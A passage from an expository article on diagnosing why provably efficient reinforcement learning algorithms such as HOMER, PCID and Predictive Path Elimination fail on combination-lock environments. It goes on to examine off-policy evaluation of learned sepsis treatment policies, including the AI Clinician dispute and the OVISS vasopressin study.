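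The probability that the assumptions are true depends on both these figures and how plausible the assumptions were to begin with. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of the assumptions and thinks that if any were false, each run would have a 50% chance of failing. After one failure, the developer should be about 47% sure of them. After three failures in three runs, the developer should be less than 1% sure.

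The runs have to be independent, with fresh episodes and fresh random choices. If a developer trains three times on the same recorded data, one unlucky dataset can spoil all three runs.

It can also be hard to tell whether a run has failed. The guarantee limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy in the class, but the developer usually doesn't know how good the best policy is. A low reward may only mean that the task is hard. Finding another policy in the class that does better by more than ε is clear evidence of failure. For example, if two runs produce policies whose values differ by more than ε, at least one of the runs has failed.

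### Suspects that are not on the list

A theorem's guarantee applies to an algorithm that runs for long enough, with correct code and working solvers, so a run may fail for reasons other than the environment.

| Suspect | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Too few episodes | Run longer and see whether the result improves. |
| A bug | Run the program on a tiny problem with a known answer. |
| A learning subproblem that the solver did not solve | Compare the model's training error with that of a hand-built solution. |
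| Code that departs from the analysed algorithm | Restore the analysed version, one change at a time, on a small problem. |
| Wrong settings, such as too few codes | Raise N or lower η. |
| An error in the proof | Look for a small environment that meets the stated assumptions but defeats the algorithm. |

The proof requires so many episodes that nobody can rule out too few episodes as the cause when HOMER fails on the 100-press lock. But a developer can still reason more loosely that if HOMER solves one lock in a few million episodes and repeatedly fails on a similar lock in the same number, the difference between the locks is a good place to look for the cause.

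Even if none of the causes in the table explains the failure, the theorem implies only that some assumption is false, not which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in 1906. A physicist derives a prediction from several hypotheses together, including some about the instruments, so a wrong prediction doesn't identify the false hypothesis. A theorem in reinforcement learning at least states many of the hypotheses explicitly. To find the false one, the developer needs further experiments whose results would differ depending on which assumption fails.

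### PCID and the zero margin

PCID's failure on the combination lock is the easiest to trace, because a short calculation predicts it. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy et al., 2019) introduced PCID for Block MDPs. Like HOMER, PCID works forward one step at a time and learns a decoder. It trains a model to predict the previous latent state and action from the current observation, using the states it has already decoded as labels. The best prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each pair of previous state and action. PCID groups observations with similar lists and treats each group as one state.

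This works only if different states have different lists, so Du and colleagues assume a margin. When every combination of previous state and action is equally likely, the lists for any two states at the same step must differ by at least some γ > 0, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. If transitions are deterministic, γ is 2, the largest possible value.

In the combination lock, the lists are as follows:

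| Previous position and button | Now in the first good position | Now in the second good position | Now jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good position, right button | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second good position, right button | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Any other combination | 0 | 0 | 1 in total |

The right button leads to each of the two good positions with equal probability, so their lists are identical, γ is 0, and more data would not help.

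Misra and colleagues knew the guarantee did not apply and ran PCID to see whether the condition mattered in practice. PCID failed at every lock length, and they found that it could not learn to separate observations of the two good positions. Its policies choose an action for each group of observations, so it had to press the same button in both positions. If the right buttons in the two positions differ at every step, this approach opens a three-press lock at most one time in eight.

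HOMER can also merge the two good positions, but its policies take the raw observations as input. PCID's zero margin caused it to fail only because its policies had only the groups as input. A developer could therefore have fixed the problem by changing either the lock or the way the policies choose actions.

The experiment alone does not show that the margin caused the failure, because the lock violates a second assumption. PCID requires every episode to start in the same state, but the lock can start in either good position. Fixing the start would not have made PCID work, however. If the lock always started in the first good position, the right button would still lead to both good positions equally often, so the calculation would still give a margin of zero.

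### HOMER and exogenous noise

HOMER later failed on a different lock. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) studied background changes that neither depend on an agent's actions nor affect its task, such as ducks moving on a pond beside the path the agent is walking along.

The lock has ten buttons and always starts in the same position. The first press can lead to either of two good lines, and at each later step one right button keeps the lock on its line. Each observation also includes H bits of noise. Each bit starts at 0 or 1 at random and flips with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does.

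Efroni and colleagues tried locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 presses, with five runs for each method and length. They counted a method as successful if, within 500,000 episodes, its average shortfall was at most half the best value. They reported the median run.

| Method | Locks solved |
|---|---|
| PPO | None |
| PPO with the exploration bonus | 5 and 10 presses |
| HOMER | None |
| Predictive Path Elimination, their new algorithm | All four |

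The episode limit may explain some of HOMER's failures. With the sample sizes from its original experiment, HOMER would need roughly 600,000 episodes for a 20-press lock and 1.2 million for a 40-press one, even without noise. The limit is less likely to explain the failures at 5 and 10 presses, where HOMER could use the same sample sizes without exceeding it.

HOMER's classifier has to distinguish real transitions from impostors, and the lights make this much easier. In a real transition, a given light has the same setting before and after the press 90% of the time. The settings match only half the time in an impostor, because the second observation comes from another episode.

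Suppose HOMER's exploration policies reach the two good positions and the jammed position equally often, and HOMER then presses a random button. With no information, a classifier has a mean squared error of 0.25. The error falls to 0.226 if its codes record the exact position, and to 0.202 if they record a single light instead. A classifier with three codes, enough to distinguish all three positions, therefore has a lower error if it uses them to record a light rather than the position.

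To locate the fault, Efroni and colleagues measured the decoder's accuracy. They drew pairs of observations and checked whether the decoder gave both the same code if and only if they came from the same position. Without exogenous noise, HOMER learned a good decoder, given enough data. With 100 noise bits, its decoder became much less accurate, while Predictive Path Elimination's stayed accurate. This suggests that the decoder was at fault, rather than policy search or the final use of the reward. However, they measured this on a two-press lock, not on the longer locks where HOMER had failed.

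It is less obvious which assumption was false, because the noisy lock is still a Block MDP if each latent state includes both the position and the setting of every light. But H lights have 2ᴴ settings, or about a trillion for a 40-press lock, so the bound in HOMER's theorem still holds but is too large to be useful. Even with five presses, there are 96 latent states per step instead of 3, and no policy can reach a particular setting of the lights with probability above 1/32. These changes raise the first term of the bound, N⁸A⁴H/η³, from about 3 × 10⁸ episodes to about 10²⁵.

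The diagnosis therefore depends on HOMER's settings. Setting N to 3 violates the condition that there be enough codes, but a developer who sets N to 96 and η to 1/32 may have violated no condition and just run too few episodes. Misra's claim covers only the first case, although the problem is the same in both.

### How Predictive Path Elimination repairs it

Predictive Path Elimination (PPE) replaces HOMER's classification problem with one in which the lights are no help. A *path* is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent follows whatever it observes. At each step, PPE does the following:

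1. It takes one path to each latent state at the previous step and extends each path by every possible action.
2. It runs these longer paths at random and records the final observations.
3. It trains a classifier to work out which path led to each observation.
4. It compares the classifier's predictions for every pair of paths. If they are nearly the same on average, it concludes that both paths lead to the same state and drops one of them.

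The agent chooses its path without looking at the lights, so the lights carry no information about the path. This argument fails for policies that react to observations, so PPE uses fixed action sequences.

In the lock, three paths extended by ten buttons give 30 paths. One path leads to each of the two good positions, and the other 28 lead to the jammed position. For a jammed observation, the ideal classifier gives each of those 28 paths a probability of 1/28, so any two of them have a gap of zero. The average gap between a good path and a jammed one is 2/30, or 0.067. PPE drops a path when the gap is at most 5/8 divided by the number of paths, here 0.021, which is between those two gaps.

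Ignoring constants, the number of episodes is S²A²H·ln(|F|SAH/δ), where S is the number of latent states without the noise and |F| is the number of candidate classifiers. The number of noise states doesn't appear. But Efroni and colleagues assume that the controllable part of the environment is nearly deterministic, with transition probabilities that differ from a deterministic model's by at most 1/(4SH) in total. With H = 40 steps and S = 3, this limit is about 0.002, and it is smaller if S counts the states at every step.

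HOMER's original lock violates this assumption badly, and no fixed sequence does well there. The two algorithms have complementary strengths:

| | No exogenous noise | Many exogenous noise states |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate good lines** | Both guarantees are useful | PPE's guarantee is useful |
| **Random moves between good positions** | HOMER's guarantee is useful | Neither guarantee is useful |

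A developer whose HOMER agent fails because of background motion should therefore check how random the controllable part of the environment is before switching to PPE.

### Later repairs

PPE also needs the environment to return to nearly the same starting state after each episode. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, considered this impractical in most real domains. Their method, AC-State, learns from one continuous stream of observations and actions. It takes two observations up to K steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Among the decoders that do this best, it chooses the one with the fewest codes. If the agent picked its actions without regard to the background, the background can't improve the predictions, so this decoder should leave it out.

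AC-State assumes that the controllable dynamics are deterministic and that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps. Lamb and colleagues concluded that K = D is enough, but Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) showed in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that the proof mistakenly relied on an unstated assumption.

To learn to tell two states apart, AC-State needs a third state from which the agent can reach both in exactly the same number of steps. Levine and colleagues call the smallest such number the *witness distance*. The proof mistakenly assumes that the witness distance never exceeds D. They found a four-state environment in which D is 3 and the largest witness distance is 4, so AC-State with K = 3 merges two states that it should keep separate. They proved that K = 2D² + D is always enough if all witness distances are finite. For D = 10, that means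 looking 210 steps ahead instead of 10.

The witness distance can also be infinite. For example, a chess piece that must move one square horizontally or vertically at every step alternates between black and white squares, so it can never reach a black square and a white square from the same starting point in the same number of moves. AC-State may then merge squares of different colours, whatever the value of K.

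Levine and colleagues created ACDF by adding a second task to AC-State, predicting the next code from the current code and action. They tested both methods in mazes with other moving agents as exogenous noise. In the ordinary maze, both learned a usable decoder in all 20 runs. In a maze with this kind of alternation, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues describe AC-State's failures as edge cases in some sense, since it should work with K = D if the agent can stay put in even one state.

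A developer who trusted the published list of assumptions could have checked every item and still been unable to explain the failures in the alternating maze.

ACDF's guarantee assumes unlimited data. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, introduces STEEL, a method with a finite sample bound. STEEL repeats a sequence of actions. Because the controllable part of the environment is deterministic, it eventually enters a cycle, and STEEL can keep returning to the same states without a reset. STEEL waits long enough between samples for the background to change, so the developer has to know an upper limit on how long the background's earlier condition affects its later one.

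STEEL still requires deterministic controllable dynamics, as does *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025). Levine, Stone and Zhang mention a 2024 algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues that allows random dynamics. However, it must be able to reset the environment to any observation it has already seen, which usually requires a simulator.

Researchers have since applied the idea to larger neural networks, where these theorems do not hold. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train a model to predict the effects of actions and to infer each action from the images just before and after it. In simple test scenes, the number of dimensions in the model's internal description matched the number of things the agent could control, even with a dot moving at random in the background. But the states and actions are continuous,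 and the model looks only one step ahead. They list AC-State's conditions and say that none of its guarantees transfer.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) proves a partial guarantee for linear systems. If a linear model infers action sequences perfectly and the data include varied enough actions, its internal representation keeps every direction in which the agent can move the system within H steps. The paper notes that the training objective can still help when the inference is imperfect, but the theorem does not cover that case.

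### A procedure for diagnosis

The cases suggest an order of work:

1. Confirm the failure with several independent runs, and show that a better policy exists.
2. Reproduce a success in a small environment where every assumption holds by construction.
3. Break one assumption at a time in that environment and see which change brings the failure back.
4. In the original environment, measure the intermediate quantities that the proof relies on, in the order in which the proof uses them.
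5. Undo the suspected violation and run the algorithm again.
6. Repair the problem, change the algorithm or abandon the approach.

For HOMER, the second step could use a three-press lock with clean observations and the correct number of codes. If HOMER fails there, the developer should suspect the implementation, the solver or the sample size before the assumptions. In the third step, the developer could add the lights, then remove them and add an unreliable button, because a test with both could not separate their effects.

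The fourth step is to go through the proof's claims in order and find the first one that fails. HOMER's proof first shows that the decoder is good, then that the exploration policies reach every latent state, and finally that the last run of PSDP returns a good policy. Checking the decoder is especially informative because, as Steier points out, a good decoder reduces a Block MDP to a small table of states, for which standard guarantees apply.

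Efroni and colleagues similarly counted two kinds of mistake that PPE made in a 7 by 7 grid world with moving ellipses drawn over the image. Merging two paths that lead to different states is dangerous, because PPE may then never explore one of the states. Keeping two paths that lead to the same state only wastes effort. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these mistakes. At 200,000 episodes per step, PPE made no dangerous mistakes. At 500,000, it made 56 wasteful ones among roughly 200,000 comparisons.

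Outside a simulator, the developer doesn't know the true latent states, but a person may be able to judge whether two observations show the same situation. The sample should include plenty of pairs that do and plenty that don't. A decoder that gives every observation its own code treats every pair as different, so if there are three equally common states, it is right about two thirds of random pairs.

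Another option is to change the noise while keeping the agent's state the same. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model trained on robot videos. The model infers a "latent action" from two successive frames, then uses it with the first frame to predict the second. Lee and colleagues gave it a first frame with one robot and a second frame in which a different robot had made the same movement. If the latent action described only the movement, the prediction should have shown the first robot.

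The prediction looked like the second robot instead. Its similarity to the correct frame was 7.3 decibels below the model's normal result, while its similarity to the second robot's frame was only 1.9 decibels below the normal result for that robot. The model had been copying the appearance of the future frame into the latent action. Lee and colleagues had predicted this leak from a proof about linear models, and the swap confirmed it in a nonlinear model.

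The fifth step matters because a false assumption may be harmless. A theorem's conditions are sufficient for success but often not necessary. For example, the Gaussian noise in HOMER's original lock technically violates the condition of disjoint observations, yet HOMER solved the lock. A developer who stops after finding one false assumption may therefore miss the real cause. Misra's word "attributed" is too strong until the developer has removed the violation and seen the algorithm recover.

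The last step sometimes requires different data rather than a better algorithm. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) studied decoders trained on videos that do not record the agent's actions. They proved that forward prediction and a contrastive method both work if the noise is independent from frame to frame. With exogenous noise, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings that include the actions. A developer who traces a failure to this cause should start recording actions instead of collecting more video.

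In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) prove that, for their class of problems, the reward any algorithm loses during learning must depend on the number of exogenous states. PPE can ignore the lights because they have nothing to do with the task, so a developer has to check that the background in the new environment is also unrelated to the task.

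### Diagnosis without a proof

Most of this procedure also works for methods without a guarantee. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), Justin Fu and colleagues studied methods that learn Q-functions with neural networks. They used small environments where they could compute exact answers, so they could replace one part of the method with a perfect version and see how much the result improved. This let them separate errors caused by limited data from errors caused by the network. They found that larger networks made learning more stable.

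Ian Osband and colleagues released the *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, or bsuite, the same year. It is a collection of small environments that each test one ability, such as exploration or memory. If an agent does well on the memory tasks but fails on the exploration tasks, its developer has good reason to start with how the agent explores.

A controlled comparison can identify a single faulty component. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) examines models similar to those of Ivashkov and colleagues, which can collapse by giving every image the same internal description. One version, trained to predict the numerical value of each action, collapsed in two of three runs on the Reacher task. The paper traces this to the training objective. A collapsed model can still predict the average action, which limits its error to the variance of the actions. That penalty may be too small to prevent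 the collapse. The proposed version must pick the correct action from a set of alternatives, so a collapsed model can do no better than chance. Three runs are a small sample, but the two versions had different objectives and used the same network for inferring actions.

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) try to identify the states where a policy goes wrong. They study families of similar tasks, such as driving a car past an obstacle to a goal, where the start and goal shift from one task to the next. They train a neural network on successful demonstrations to score each state. The score should be negative in unsafe states and non-negative along safe routes, and it should fall with every step towards the goal and from one task to the next. They then run a new policy on unseen tasks and flag each state where the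 score breaks one of these rules.

In the experiments, policies with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. The method needs demonstrations and deterministic environments, and its theorem covers only the demonstrated routes. On a new route, a flagged violation helps the developer locate a possible problem but doesn't explain it. The policy may have made a mistake or found a good route unlike the demonstrations, or the network's score may be wrong.

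A proof adds three things to these tools. It provides a list of conditions, which is complete if the theorem is correct and the developer ran the analysed algorithm for long enough. It shows which intermediate quantities to measure and sometimes what values to expect, as with PPE's gaps of 0 and 0.067. It also lets researchers find some failures on paper, as with PCID's zero margin. It does not show which condition is most likely to explain a failure, or that a violated condition caused it.

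Even a faulty proof can help diagnose a failure. Experiments alone would have revealed AC-State's problem with alternating environments only if someone had happened to test one. By examining the proof, Levine and colleagues could identify the step that failed, construct environments that exposed it, and work out how far ahead AC-State would have to look.

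## Applying the checks in medicine

Nearly every hospital that adopts a learned treatment policy is a new environment for it, because the patients, staff and equipment differ from those the training data came from. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a policy may fail at a different hospital, or at the same one a year later if treatment standards shift.

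The differences between hospitals can be large. Doctors treating septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection, usually start with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin. In the records collected for *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), doctors at a Boston hospital added vasopressin for about half of the patients, while doctors in a database covering 208 other hospitals did so for only a fifth.

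An algorithm can't simply learn from scratch in each hospital. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles that are common when reinforcement learning involves people. The algorithm can't train for long in the real environment or a faithful simulator, and the environment often changes before the next deployment. Most medical research therefore uses *offline* learning, which works from existing patient records.

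Moving a policy to a new hospital is harder than moving a prediction model. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a prediction model only has to stay accurate for the new patients, whereas a policy also has to work in the situations its own decisions create. Even prediction models often fail this easier test. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, detected only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent validation, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

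### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when.

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which describes a policy for choosing doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors.

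| Component | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Data | 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital |
| Time step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis |
| States | 750 groups of similar patient records, based on 48 variables |
| Actions | 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels |
| Reward | +100 if the patient survived for 90 days, −100 if not |

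They counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting model. They did this 500 times with different groupings of the patients and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value.

Researchers then tested the AI Clinician's policy on a second database with 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals. The doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9, compared with 84.5 for the AI Clinician. The policy would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended.

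### Estimating a policy's value from records

The AI Clinician did not treat any of these patients, so Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate its value from the treatments doctors had chosen. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. They used a form of *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy.

For each decision, the method divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that the doctors would. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios:

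w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ).

The estimated value is the average of weight times reward over all patients. If the new policy recommends exactly one action in each situation, a patient's weight becomes zero as soon as one action in their treatment differs from the recommendation.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and at each decision the doctors choose the recommended action half of the time. After two decisions, about 250 patients have had exactly the recommended treatment. Each has a weight of 4, because the doctors would produce this sequence one time in four. If 200 of them survive, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 4 × 200 / 1,000, or 80%. The number of matching patients falls quickly with more decisions:

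| Decisions | Matching patients if doctors agree 50% of the time | Weight of each | Matching patients if doctors agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 800 |
| 2 | 250 | 4 | 640 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 328 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 107 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 8,192 | 55 |

After ten decisions, the estimate may depend on one patient. The estimated survival rate is 102% if that patient survives and 0% otherwise. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. It would give 100% or 0%, which are possible survival rates but no more informative.

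Results on real data are similar. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a sepsis policy and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, with records covering an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action left only 167 usable patients.

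Later policies have larger effective sample sizes, but these are still small. *Smart Imitator* compares seven learned sepsis policies with effective sample sizes between 80 and 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the doctors' own policy. Four of the seven had a lower estimated value than the doctors' policy but also a lower estimated mortality, so whether they improve on it depends on which measure the reader trusts.

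### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a strange result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had already found the same problem in a 2018 study. A no-treatment policy matches only patients who received no treatment, and they are usually less ill. The policy therefore gets credit in the evaluation for the survival of relatively healthy people.

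Jeter and colleagues argued that this also makes the AI Clinician look better than it is, because a policy that departs from the doctors' choices in difficult cases isn't evaluated on those cases. They built their own version from the data of 5,366 patients. In one case it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. They also objected to the four-hour steps, since blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record may then show a vasopressor dose alongside normal blood pressure.

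In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready to direct treatment. They agreed that importance weighting makes the no-treatment policy look better than it is, but denied that this explained their result, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and different patients, and had shown only one hand-picked case.

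The reply answers some criticisms better than others. Jeter and colleagues did test a different system, so their example provides little evidence about the AI Clinician itself. Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' treatment, close to the actual 22.5%, but this tests the model only on treatment that doctors already gave. A policy can also recommend plenty of drugs while its score depends on a few unrepresentative patients.

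The estimated value of 84.5 is itself a reason for doubt. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula that converts a value into a mortality rate m. With the AI Clinician's discount of 0.99 per step and about 14 steps per patient,

value ≈ 0.99¹⁴ × 100 × (1 − 2m).

The doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the actual hospital mortality of 16.4%. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1.4%, which would mean that better doses of two familiar treatments would have prevented most of the deaths. The original paper notes that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed, so an error in the estimate is a much more likely explanation.

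Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more patients in the evaluation by assuming that the policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This prevents weights of zero but makes little practical difference. If the doctors were equally likely to choose any of the 25 actions, one mismatch would still make a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

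The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a random policy and a no-treatment policy and got similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear right.

### Which assumptions patient records can test

Importance weighting gives the right answer on average only under certain assumptions.

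| Assumption | Can patient records test it? |
|---|---|
| Doctors sometimes chose what the new policy would choose, in every situation it would meet. | Partly. A small effective sample size or a few huge weights are warnings. |
| The estimated probabilities of the doctors' actions are right. | Partly. The developer can compare them with choices in held-out records. |
| The state includes everything in the records that affected both treatment and outcome. | Partly. The developer can check whether earlier events improve the predictions. |
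| No unrecorded cause affected both treatment and outcome. | No |
| Future patients and practice will resemble those in the records. | Only for past changes |

Repeating the analysis can reveal problems with the state. Gottesman and colleagues divided patient records into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that sepsis policies can also change substantially with the input variables, time step, reward or random seed. If small choices in the analysis change the recommended treatment, the records do not clearly support any of the resulting policies.

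The assumption about unrecorded causes is the hardest to defend. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, says it is "rarely true" for these models. One important unrecorded cause is a decision to stop trying to save a very ill patient. Doctors may then withdraw vasopressors and give only comfort care. The patient dies soon afterwards, but the data may not show why the dose fell.

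Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients by removing anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer receiving them when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule can miss a patient who survives slightly longer or whose doctors reduce the dose gradually.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested two learned policies by changing one measurement at a time. In one test, they replaced each patient's lactate level with 15 values from low to very high. High blood lactate is a sign of severe shock, so treatment should normally increase. But one policy, MedDT, reduced its combined dose of fluids and vasopressors by about 15% at moderate to high levels. The other, HCT-RL, increased it by about 10%.

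The usual scores had favoured MedDT. It imitated the doctors much more closely and had a slightly higher estimated value, 65.29 compared with 63.43. Ren and Liao attribute its behaviour to doctors withdrawing care from dying patients, a pattern MedDT could copy because its inputs included earlier doses. This explanation is plausible, but they could not check it directly because the data had no labels for comfort care. The two policies also differed in their training methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a developer can run this test without knowing the cause, and a dose that falls as shock worsens is a good reason not to deploy a policy.

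### Moving a policy to another hospital

Ren and Liao also ran two of their tests on a newer database, MIMIC-IV, without retraining the models. When low blood pressure came with other signs of shock, MedDT gave lower vasopressor doses than it did for low blood pressure alone, while HCT-RL gave higher ones. But the old and new databases both come from a Boston hospital and cover overlapping years, so this is a weak test of transfer between hospitals.

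*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tested transfer to another country using records of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, which lacked several variables in the American data. The researchers retrained their reward model without those variables and transferred it unchanged, but they retrained the treatment policies on the Amsterdam data. The result is therefore evidence about the learning method, but it gives little information about how an American policy would have performed in Amsterdam.

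Emergency care is another new environment, because patients arrive with fewer test results and their doctors have had less time to respond. In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) learned a separate policy from records that began when patients arrived at 14 Pennsylvania hospitals. This avoids the transfer problem, but each new setting needs its own data.

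Larger comparisons exist for prediction models. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting models to a new hospital, using 216,536 ICU stays from three databases. Fine-tuning, the most common approach, consistently underperformed. A treatment policy faces at least the same difficulties, and its developer usually can't see what would have happened if clinicians had followed its recommendations.

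### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study by Kalimouttou and colleagues avoids several weaknesses of the earlier research. It addresses a narrower question, when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The algorithm makes one yes-or-no decision each hour. Its reward combines survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ function and the norepinephrine dose.

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did.

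When an hour's treatment agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting when lactate is above a fixed level, did worse than the doctors. Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for associations that should not exist, such as one between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block. They found none, which is some evidence against a general flaw in the analysis.

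Other checks were less reassuring. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weight on each part of the reward. Adjusting for hospital characteristics in the Pennsylvania data gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval that just included no effect.

They estimated that a hidden cause could explain the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and dying by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. A hidden cause that strong is quite possible, because the records left out the source of the infection and how quickly doctors controlled it.

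Another possible explanation is how ill the patients were. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) attributes survival mainly to the severity of sepsis when vasopressin begins rather than to exact timing. If so, starting early may look beneficial partly because patients who start early are less ill when they begin treatment.

In OVISS, agreement with the rule was associated with 53% lower odds of needing kidney support. However, The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin showed no significant reduction in mortality and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials did not test this rule, so the results could all be right, but hidden confounding may explain part of the large difference in OVISS. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that the rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it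 at the bedside.

### What many hospitals show and what a proof shows

Validation in many hospitals exposes practical problems that a mathematical proof would not reveal, because the proof assumes they are absent. In the AI Clinician's second database, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Many hospitals had also not recorded the infusion rates that the study needed.

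Counting hospitals can overstate the evidence, though. Of the 227 outside hospitals in OVISS, 19 supplied 91% of the patients. The other 208 supplied only 910 patients in total, or about four each. Four patients are too few to judge whether the rule succeeded in a hospital, so the zero-failure bound in the second section doesn't apply to all 227 hospitals. The hospitals may also share a bias. If doctors everywhere give different treatment to patients they expect to die, the same false association can appear in every database.

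A proof shows how the required amount of data grows and when more data cannot help. Steier describes guarantees for "pessimistic" offline algorithms, which assign low values to actions that the records poorly support. The number of records they need grows with a *concentrability coefficient*, which measures how poorly the data cover the situations that the target policy would visit. If the policy would visit a situation that never occurs under past practice, the coefficient is infinite, and no number of additional records from hospitals with the same practice would fix this.

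A theorem of this kind can also apply to a hospital that no study has included, if the theorem's conditions hold there. Because the theorem assumes there is no hidden confounding, its proof cannot resolve the main doubt about OVISS, though a randomised trial can.

Zhao finds that such prospective evaluations are scarce and that most studies rely only on estimates from old records. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a prospective study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, with more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But doctors chose which alerts to act on, and TREWS predicts sepsis rather than recommending doses.

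A trial also tests how doctors use the advice. If they sometimes ignore it, the treatment patients receive depends on both the doctors and the policy. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined this by giving critical care physicians patient cases with AI advice. Experts had rated the possible treatment combinations, and the study compared the physicians' choices with the result of always following the advice. It also counted choices that were close to a recommendation but not identical to it. This kind of study can show whether advice improves decisions, but not whether it saves lives.

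### Algorithms that may return no policy

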